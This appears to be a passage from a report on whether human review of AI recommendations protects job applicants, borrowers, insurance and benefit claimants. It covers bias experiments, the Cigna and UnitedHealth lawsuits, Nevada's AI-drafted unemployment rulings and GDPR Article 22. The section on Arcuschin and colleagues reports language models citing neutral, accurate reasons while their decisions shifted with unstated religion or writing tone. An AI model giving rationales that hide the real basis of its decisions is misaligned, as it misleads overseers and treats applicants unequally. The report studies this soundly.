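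Showing the rationale only on request takes almost no extra work. There is little direct evidence on whether it helps, since Buçinca and colleagues' button hid the recommendation as well as the explanation. People often don't open optional material, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't open the links. Skipping the rationale may do no harm if the reviewer reads the file instead, but she may just accept the recommendation on its own. She is also most likely to ask for the rationale when she is unsure, which may be when a fluent argument sways her most. This option seems best suited to experienced reviewers with short files, who can form a view quickly and then use the rationale to look up a date or a sum.

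Showing the rationale only after the reviewer has made a first decision is the most studied change, but the evidence is mixed. In a study by Khanna and colleagues, medical students all gave a first opinion, yet wrong advice still moved them away from correct diagnoses, and moved them further when it came with reasons. This change also requires the most work from reviewers, who have to assess the whole file before they get any help. It suits serious, fairly rare decisions made by people who could decide well alone.

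Recording the reviewer's first decision is useful even if she then changes her mind too easily, because the office can see where she initially disagreed with the model. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 files, a caseworker working alone is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 260 files, including 80 of the model's 100 errors. The office could send those 260 to a second caseworker instead of letting the first one defer to the model. The other 20 errors would go unnoticed, or more if the caseworker and the model tend to misread the same documents.

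A full first decision on every file would take up most of the time that the model saves, so the city could ask for a partial one. Before seeing any output, the caseworker could enter the household's average income and mark each deposit as income or not. This would take a few minutes, and she would have to decide for herself what the €1,200 was. None of these experiments tested a partial first decision, but a trial with seeded errors could show whether it helps caseworkers catch more of them than a 30-second wait does.

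## Does human review protect job applicants and borrowers?

Employers and lenders have people check a model's recommendations partly because the model may treat some groups worse than others. Such unfair treatment is harder to catch than the mistake in the housing claim, which broke a written rule. A recruiter or loan officer often can't tell from one file whether a rejection is unfair, and rarely finds out later.

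### Shortlists and credit memos

According to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), employers use language models to evaluate candidates, match them to jobs and rank them. Some recruiters use the models for single decisions, while other employers build them into their whole recruitment process. A rationale, such as "strong sales record, limited progression", can then appear beside each name on the shortlist.

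The reviewer is usually a recruiter or the hiring manager, and she reads quickly. In the experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people about a minute per résumé to match the time pressure of real screening. At that pace, 200 applications take more than three hours, so a manager with a ranked list may start at the top and stop once she has enough people to interview, without reading the rationales for those at the bottom. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, but that figure doesn't show how much of each application the reviewers read.

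In lending, an AI-written rationale can appear in the credit memo, which describes the borrower's finances and proposes a decision. A loan officer traditionally writes the memo, and a senior colleague or a committee approves it. If a language model drafts the memo, the loan officer becomes its first reviewer. She usually has fewer files than a recruiter, but they are longer and contain more figures that she can check against the borrower's accounts. However, the senior colleague may assume that the loan officer formed her own view while writing the memo, when she only edited the model's draft.

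### Nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done

Employers and banks get selective feedback, meaning they learn whether a decision was right only when they accept the applicant. An employer that hires an unsuitable person will usually notice within months, but if it rejects someone who would have done the job well, it does not find out. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

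In an invented example, a large retailer receives 1,000 applications for similar jobs. The model recommends hiring 200 people and rejecting 800. Of the 200 people recommended for hiring, 150 would do well in the job, as would 200 of the 800 recommended for rejection. The recruiter hires all 200 and also overrides eight of the rejections, choosing no better than chance. On average, two of those eight do well.

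A year later, the reviewer sees that 75% of the people the model chose succeeded, compared with 25% of those she chose by overriding its rejections. She may sensibly conclude that she should stop overriding them. But the retailer also turned away 198 people who would have done well, and they don't appear in its records as mistakes. Her eight overrides are the only evidence about the rejected group, and they are too few for her to learn much about it. There was a one in ten chance that none of the eight would do well, which would have made the model's rejections look perfect.

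If a retailer's reviewer accepts every rejection the model recommends, she gets no evidence about how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the model wrongly rejects almost everyone who changed careers after 40. The retailer will then have hardly any such employees whose success could show that the model is wrong, and a new model trained on the retailer's records may learn the same mistake.

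Loan officers can get little feedback even on applications they approve. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes defaults on commercial loans as extremely rare and notes that banks and borrowers typically renegotiate the terms. A loan officer might therefore approve poor recommendations for years before a loan visibly fails.

An employer can get some of the missing evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants. The interviews can show that some were better than the AI's rationales suggested, though not how they would perform in the job. To get similar evidence, a bank would have to lend money to people it expects to default, which costs much more than an interview.

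### Choosing between equally good candidates

Since recruiters learn so little from rejections, they would have to notice a biased recommendation when they see it. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people correct such recommendations. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 US participants recruited online. The participants were not professional recruiters, but many had some experience of hiring or managing people.

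For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés, all from men, and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had picked work histories for them that earlier raters considered similarly good. Two of the four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The résumés indicated race or ethnicity through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him.

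Participants screened candidates for one job without AI and then for three jobs with simulated AI recommendations, shown as a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. According to the instructions, they might also see information about why the AI had made a prediction. None of the conditions included a written rationale, so the experiment measured the effect of a biased recommendation on its own.

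Some participants saw only well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer, and others only low-paid ones, such as housekeeper. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified people, so they always chose more from one group than the other. The table gives estimates from Wilson and colleagues' statistical model of how often they chose both White candidates.

| Recommendations | Both White candidates chosen, well-paid jobs | Both White candidates chosen, low-paid jobs |
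|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

The researchers copied the moderate bias towards White candidates from three language models that they had tested on matching résumés to job descriptions. With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended only one group, participants resisted a little but still followed it in most cases.

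These results don't show overreliance in the usual sense, because no recommendation was clearly wrong. With four similar candidates and four minutes, a participant could reasonably use the ticks to break a tie. But if thousands of recruiters break ties with the same biased system, its bias determines which of the similar candidates are chosen. The experiment doesn't show what recruiters would do if the system rejected someone who was clearly the best candidate.

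Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them were only partly protected from its bias. Their choices changed by only about 4 percentage points when it recommended only the stereotypical group, meaning White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones, but by about 49 points when it recommended only the opposite group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits another experiment they cite, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they had noticed the bias.

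The measure that seemed to help was an implicit association test, which times people as they sort words and pictures to see which they link most readily. Participants who took a test about race and status before choosing candidates made less stereotypical choices, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons. This evidence is limited because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. In the comparison with Asian candidates, participants mainly chose fewer of them for low-paid jobs. The analysis also didn't find that the test made people follow the AI significantly less, so the test may have affected their own stereotypes rather than their reliance on the recommendations.

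In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said she did not want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI. She also wanted developers to reduce bias in the systems and governments to set policy.

### Professionals who mostly went their own way

Professionals might be more independent. EU data-protection and AI law relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

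The "applicants" were 528 members of the public. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received money and decided how much to repay, as a stand-in for a loan. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

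A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The AI's explanations were plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. For example, the generic AI might show "Male + +" and "Female − −". The researchers also told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

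This should have made the bias easy to correct, but the professionals followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55%, while a coin toss would have matched the AI's choice 50% of the time. The data fit both of the Commission's descriptions: EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the unfair AI as the fair one.

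Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, only the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

The reviewers' own preferences also affected when they overrode the AI. Before seeing any applicants, they had rated how important each characteristic was and said which type of applicant they favoured. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who favoured a group chose its members more often, and this tendency was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Human review could therefore introduce bias as well as correct it. For example, a German manager who preferred Germans could accept the generic AI's choice of a German and override the fair AI's choice of an Italian.

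Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did by overriding it. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also said they needed feedback on whether decisions had been correct and more guidance on when to override.

The experiment is a limited model of recruitment, because adding numbers is a narrow job and real applicants have more to offer than age, income and an interview grade. But it shows that human judgement is not a neutral standard for correcting a biased system. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which the gap between men and women in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller when a simple language model screened applications than when recruiters screened them by hand. If recruiters had overridden that model to suit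 their own preferences, they might have restored some of the gap.

It is unclear why the professionals followed the AI so much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The professionals compared dissimilar applicants rather than near-equals, and the researchers had warned some of them about discrimination. They had also stated their own criteria before seeing any recommendation. Any of these differences could matter as much as their professional experience.

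### Loan officers, and the missing test

Like the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most managers at a large bank gave algorithmic advice little weight. *Managers versus Machines* cites work by Carter and Hersh (2020), who partnered with the bank to predict how loans would perform. Most of the managers did not change their beliefs when they saw the algorithm's insights.

Managers who keep their own beliefs could help or hurt a borrower. A manager who knows that a builder has just won a two-year contract should not defer to a forecast based on last year's accounts. But she may also keep an unfounded belief about builders. We can't tell which beliefs were justified just from the fact that managers kept them.

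A reviewer's scepticism about AI is not reliable protection either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they distrust AI may accept its advice by default when a system gives inconsistent recommendations.

None of these studies tested whether a language model's written rationale makes recruiters or loan officers more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Wilson and colleagues used ticks and crosses, Gaudeul and colleagues used plus and minus signs, and Carter and Hersh's work predates the current use of language models to write reasons. The nearest evidence is the MIT Solve experiment, in which written rationales made screeners more likely to go along with rejections on subjective criteria. Job applications involve many such criteria, as do loans to new businesses, where the lender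 has to judge the owner's plans. One could reasonably expect a similar effect there, but bankers who largely ignore a score might also ignore a written rationale.

A trial with loan officers should include some credit files where the figures contradict the memo and some where the memo's figures are right but the model judged them more harshly than it would for another borrower. The second kind of error is much harder to find.

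### True reasons applied unequally

In another invented example, a company wants a team leader and asks for evidence of progression. Emre has worked for the same firm for six years and had one promotion. The model recommends "reject", and its rationale is "limited progression, with one promotion in six years". The recruiter checks his résumé and finds that this is correct. Progression is relevant to the job and the rationale does not mention his name or background, so she accepts the recommendation.

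Another recruiter has the file of Jonas, whose career is almost identical. The model recommends "interview" because of "a stable record, including a promotion". That description is also correct. Each rationale passes a careful check, and the unfairness shows only when the two are compared. A recruiter can confirm from Emre's file that he had one promotion, but not whether one is too few.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models' reasoning. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications in pairs that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and counted how often the decision changed. They called a bias "unverbalized" if the models cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

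Two loan applications had identical financial details and differed only in one sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who checked the ratio in either file would have found it correct. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

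The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, are too small for a reviewer to notice. Suppose 100 applicants have names like Emre's, 100 have names like Jonas's, and all have similar careers. The model rejects 40 in Emre's group and 36 in the other, always giving limited progression as the reason. About four rejections are due to the bias, but nothing in the 40 files shows which four. A recruiter who knew about the bias could not fix it by overriding all 40, because she would also reverse 36 rejections that the model would have made anyway.

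A reviewer could not correct for bias by always favouring one group, because the direction of the bias depends on the system. All the unverbalized gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, reported the opposite in some systems, with discrimination especially against Black men. The model in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* gave gender and ethnicity very little weight.

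The hidden factors included tone as well as demographic traits. Two of Google's Gemma models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loans when the application was written formally. A borrower who writes casually might therefore be rejected and told only about his debts. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to users to decide which factors are legitimate, but a loan officer can't judge a factor she doesn't know about.

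These results also have limitations. The models wrote their reasoning about the altered applications before deciding, but an office might show its reviewers a different text. About a third of the detected biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and changing one attribute may sometimes have changed other things too. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models. The study shows that neutral reasons can accompany a biased decision, but it doesn't show how often people would accept those reasons, because it did not include human reviewers.

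Asking the model to mention sensitive attributes would not necessarily help. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned them without being asked, and in loan applications it described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A reviewer might find that reassuring, but it is only the model's own account of its decision.

The company could instead define progression before anyone applies, for example as at least two promotions in six years. The recruiter could then check the standard as well as the facts. Under this rule, Emre's rejection would be correct, but the recommendation to interview Jonas would be a mistake because he did not qualify. She would find that mistake only if she checked interview recommendations as carefully as rejections.

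## Does human review protect people who claim insurance or public benefits?

People who claim insurance or public benefits have two advantages over job applicants. A policy or statute sets out what they can claim, so reviewers can check a recommendation against a rule. Claimants can also usually appeal a refusal, which lets someone else check the reviewers' decision. Even so, patients in the United States are suing several large health insurers, alleging that they refused claims without proper review.

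One of the two best-documented lawsuits concerns a system that compares billing codes, and the other concerns a system that predicts how many days of care a patient will need. They show how little human sign-off may involve. Neither involves rationales from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about written rationales.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a claim-review process at the insurer Cigna. Cigna's coverage policies specify which diagnoses justify a given test or treatment. If a claim lacks a suitable diagnosis code, PxDx sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can approve the denial.

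In 2023, ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. According to a later ProPublica article, which the campaign group PNHP reposted, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. A former Cigna doctor recalled medical directors telling her that they couldn't do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, which is more than 60 doctors working full-time for the two months.

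In the resulting lawsuit's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients allege that Cigna promised that physicians would make decisions but denied claims in batches, with "only superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies in the same report that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that the process was designed to speed up approvals. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

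No court has decided whether the patients or Cigna are right. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified specific plan terms that entitled them to those benefits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The judge let some of the patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair-competition law. At that stage, a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible, according to Courthouse News.

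By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

A very short review is not always careless. If a policy covers a blood test for five diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, a doctor can confirm the mismatch in seconds. But she would have to open the medical record to discover that the patient has one of those diagnoses and the clinic left out the code. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the test was necessary. That would correct the mistake, but only for patients who appeal.

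### UnitedHealth and the predicted number of days

Estimating how long an elderly patient needs care after leaving hospital requires more judgement than comparing codes. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, makes this estimate by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it cut off care based on the prediction instead of physicians' decisions. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by the industry critic Wendell Potter in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

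The most serious allegation about the reviewers is that managers set them a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is less than five hours on a 20-day prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes this allegation to an investigation by the health-news site STAT. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, automation bias would be a poor explanation for why they accepted the predictions, because an employee could know that a patient needed another week and still have a strong reason to follow the model.

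UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide and denies that it makes coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for later but ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about what the tool was for and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who made recommendations on care. It may withhold the source code and the data.

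The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show that the tool caused the extra denials or that they were wrong.

The lawsuit survives because of a promise in UnitedHealth's policy documents, not a general right to human review. The documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid for a service they didn't get. On this theory, even a member whose claims UnitedHealth always paid may have overpaid for her insurance. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked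 the court to approve a class action.

A prediction such as "17 days" gives a reviewer almost nothing to verify. A language model could add that the patient can walk 50 metres unaided, with a page number, and a doctor could check that. But the added text would also make a perfunctory review harder to detect. Patients could cite Cigna's batch denials, and the average of 1.2 seconds spent on each case, as signs that nobody had considered their cases individually. A denial with three paragraphs about one patient's knee would look individually considered even if no doctor had read it.

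### Rules that only a clinician may deny care

Under several rules, only a clinician may deny care. The patients suing Cigna rely on a section of California's Health and Safety Code that lets only licensed physicians or other competent health professionals deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, extended that section to AI, so software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

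A doctor who looks only at codes and a coverage policy would struggle to meet that standard. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and it does not require the doctor to read the record before the model's output. If the model also summarises the clinical history, she could read that summary and still see only what the model selected. The insurer must meet deadlines for its decisions, but it chooses how many cases she gets in a day.

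Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has used a similar safeguard since January 2026. In a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies in six states use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds. Only a licensed clinician can decide that Medicare should not pay. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinicians therefore work for companies that generally earn more when they refuse more requests, which is a reason to ask how long clinicians get per case and whether anyone outside the company checks their refusals.

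Both rules require a clinician for denials but allow software to help approve care without one. This makes sense if a wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful payment, and it saves doctors' time for decisions that could hurt someone. But the clinician may see little except recommended denials. If nineteen out of twenty are correct, denial will soon feel like the normal answer, and she will see few approved cases of similar patients for comparison.

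### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's use of a Google language model is much closer to the housing office case, because the model writes the decision. When a worker or employer appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing. After the hearing, the referee used to study the evidence and write the ruling. Under the new process, the model reads the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve.

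Nevada had a large backlog from the pandemic and few people who could clear it. Its chief information officer for employment, Carl Stanfield, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that referees need specialised legal knowledge, so hiring more staff was not an easy solution. In its own description of the tool, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, Nevada gives consistency as another aim and says the tool will free referees for "critical analysis". Consistency is valuable if the model reads the law correctly, but a model that misreads a rule could make the same mistake in every appeal that depends on that rule, while each referee sees only a few of them.

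The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* gives the most detailed account of the workflow. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, whereas a person takes between 10 minutes and several hours. Human review then adds 10 to 30 minutes, so the new process would take 15 to 35 minutes. It would be slower for the simplest appeals, but would save at least two hours and 25 minutes on an appeal that used to take three hours.

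Half an hour may be enough to check a draft if the referee used to spend most of those three hours typing up a decision she had already reached. But if she spent them comparing testimony with payslips, she now has far less time to notice a contradiction. An expert quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". Fortune (2024) also reported concerns that people would only glance at cases, which could hurt claimants with complicated circumstances.

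The referee has one advantage over most of the reviewers in the experiments because she heard the witnesses before she saw the draft. She may already have a view and may remember something that the transcript doesn't convey. This is similar to deciding before reading the draft, although the process as described doesn't require her to record her view.

Google's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. In the state's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, who directs the employment department, said both problems had been fixed. The second problem is the same kind of error as the one in the housing claim, and a referee could not notice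 it from the draft alone.

Some objections concern how referees will change as they use the system. State senator Skip Daly predicted that people would "get used to it" and then "get comfortable with it". Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, considered Google's platform secure but warned that reviewers might trust the model's decisions too much. Another senator, Dina Neal, objected that claimants' consent is not required.

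In March, Nevada was still preparing to use AI for unemployment appeals, according to an Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The backlog had subsided by then, which weakens the original case for speed. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use and says claimants can't opt out. The most useful evidence now would be how often referees change the AI's drafts, and how often a later appeal or court overturns rulings they issued without changing the draft.

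### Reviewers who defer selectively

Two large experiments with public-sector decisions suggest that whether people defer to a machine's advice depends on what the advice is and whom it concerns. Critics in Nevada, by contrast, assume that people will trust the machine.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how readily people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more, so the experiments showed no general automation bias in this sense. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who ran the experiments, call this selective adherence.

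The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes from one experiment with members of the public.

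These results are consistent with Skitka's evidence of automation bias among students, because people can rely too much on an algorithm and just as much on a colleague. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice.

Selective adherence, in which reviewers follow a model's advice more often when it fits what they already believe, is easy to miss in an office's overall statistics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 benefit claims as fraudulent, 50 from Dutch families and 50 from families with a migrant background. A caseworker who adheres selectively overrides 30 of the first 50 and 10 of the second. Overall, she accepts 60% of the wrong flags, which is poor but shows that she catches some errors. She accepts 40% of them for Dutch families and 80% for families with a migrant background, so her review is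 three times as likely to protect a Dutch family from a false accusation.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the direction of the error matters. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a human colleague or an AI.

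| Proposed mark of 5 | Average distance from fair mark, "human" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had proposed it ended up further from the fair mark. The raw difference is about 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate 22% after adjusting for differences such as teachers' subjects and regions. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

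The table also shows that, under both labels, teachers stayed further from the fair mark when the proposal was too generous than when it was too harsh. They gave students more benefit of the doubt than the checklist justified, and the AI label seems to have reduced this generosity. A similar effect in a benefits office would make caseworkers slightly less willing to overturn a wrongful refusal if they knew it came from a model.

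That is still an extrapolation, because each teacher marked one exercise, the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, and neither "grader" gave a rationale. Goulas and colleagues explain the effect mainly by the AI's perceived competence, but teachers rated competence after marking, and they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both situations. This makes the explanation less convincing than the effect itself. The result is consistent with the MIT Solve experiment, where rationales raised compliance only with rejections.

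### A wrongful denial may never appear in the records

Errors against claimants are also less likely to be discovered than errors in their favor. An insurer learns that it wrongly denied a claim only if the patient appeals, which requires her to understand the letter, meet a deadline and find the evidence, perhaps while she is ill. Patients rarely report a wrongful payment, but it stays in the insurer's accounts, where an auditor can find it. Unemployment benefits differ somewhat, because a former employer may also challenge an award.

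Potter's newsletter reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans within Medicare, denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans overturned more than 80% of those. Roughly 310,000 appeals succeeded, but patients did not appeal the other 2.8 million denials.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the unchallenged denials were also wrong. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer misread the file she had, because the appeal may have brought new information. But if only one in nine of the unchallenged denials was wrong, they would contain about as many errors as the appeals corrected.

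The same caution applies to the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The 90% figure therefore does not measure the tool's accuracy, and appeals this rare can reveal little about it.

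This makes a careful reviewer look worse to her manager than a careless one. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommended denials, 100 of them wrong. One accepts them all. The other overrides 60 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 60 of the correct ones. Each claim is worth $2,000, and 12% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win.

| Invented example | Accepts every denial | Overrides 120 |
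|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 40 |
| Successful appeals | 12 | About 5 |
| Wrongly denied patients who never appeal | 88 | About 35 |
| Wrongful payments | 0 | 60 |
| Paid out before any appeals | $0 | $240,000 |

The manager can see that the second reviewer cost the company $240,000 and prevented about seven successful appeals, but not that the company owed half of that money or that 53 more patients received care they were entitled to. If she rewards reviewers for what she can see, they will learn to accept denials whether or not they come with a persuasive rationale.

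Appeals can also come too late. A successful appeal may recover a family's money, but not the weeks of rehabilitation a patient missed because she went home early. A tenant may win her housing allowance after she has lost the flat.

If the office sends claimants the written rationale, it might help them more than it helps reviewers. The woman in the housing example knows that her sister lent her the €1,200. If the refusal letter listed that money as income, she could quickly spot the error that the caseworker missed. A vague sentence such as "your income exceeds the limit" would give her much less to contest. But the fluent rationale that persuaded the caseworker might also convince her that an appeal was hopeless.

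## What do laws that demand human review require of the reviewer?

In the EU, the UK and California, a decision can fall outside the rules for automated decisions if a human reviewer is involved. An organisation therefore has a legal reason to employ a reviewer even if she never catches a mistake. To stop organisations from using reviewers merely to avoid those rules, lawmakers, courts and regulators have tried to define what a reviewer must do for her review to count.

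In a hypothetical case, an international company uses a language model to screen applicants for a warehouse manager's job that requires two years' experience of managing staff. The model recommends rejecting one applicant and produces a fluent rationale, giving as the reason that she has managed staff for only one year. A recruiter, who has been trained on the system and has full authority to override it, reads the rationale and agrees within 40 seconds without opening the CV. The second page of the CV lists another 18 months in charge of a night shift, under the job title "coordinator".

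Neither the laws below nor the rules that allow only clinicians to deny care set a minimum time for a review. Her 40-second review is therefore not in itself a breach. The legal question is whether she did enough in that time.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job application can be such a decision. A company may make these decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the company must provide safeguards, including letting the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

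If the recruiter's 40-second review is enough to make the rejection a human decision, Article 22 does not apply, so the applicant cannot use it to have a person look at her case. A perfunctory review could therefore leave her worse off than no review.

The EU Court of Justice considered a related problem in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it to be protected, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

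According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German judges' statement that, in practice, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference because they followed the scores almost every time.

By the same logic, the model's "reject" might count as the decision if the company's recruiters almost always follow it. But the court was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could lose their right to information about how SCHUFA had calculated the score. That is less of a problem when one employer both runs the model and makes the decision, so the ruling may not fully apply.

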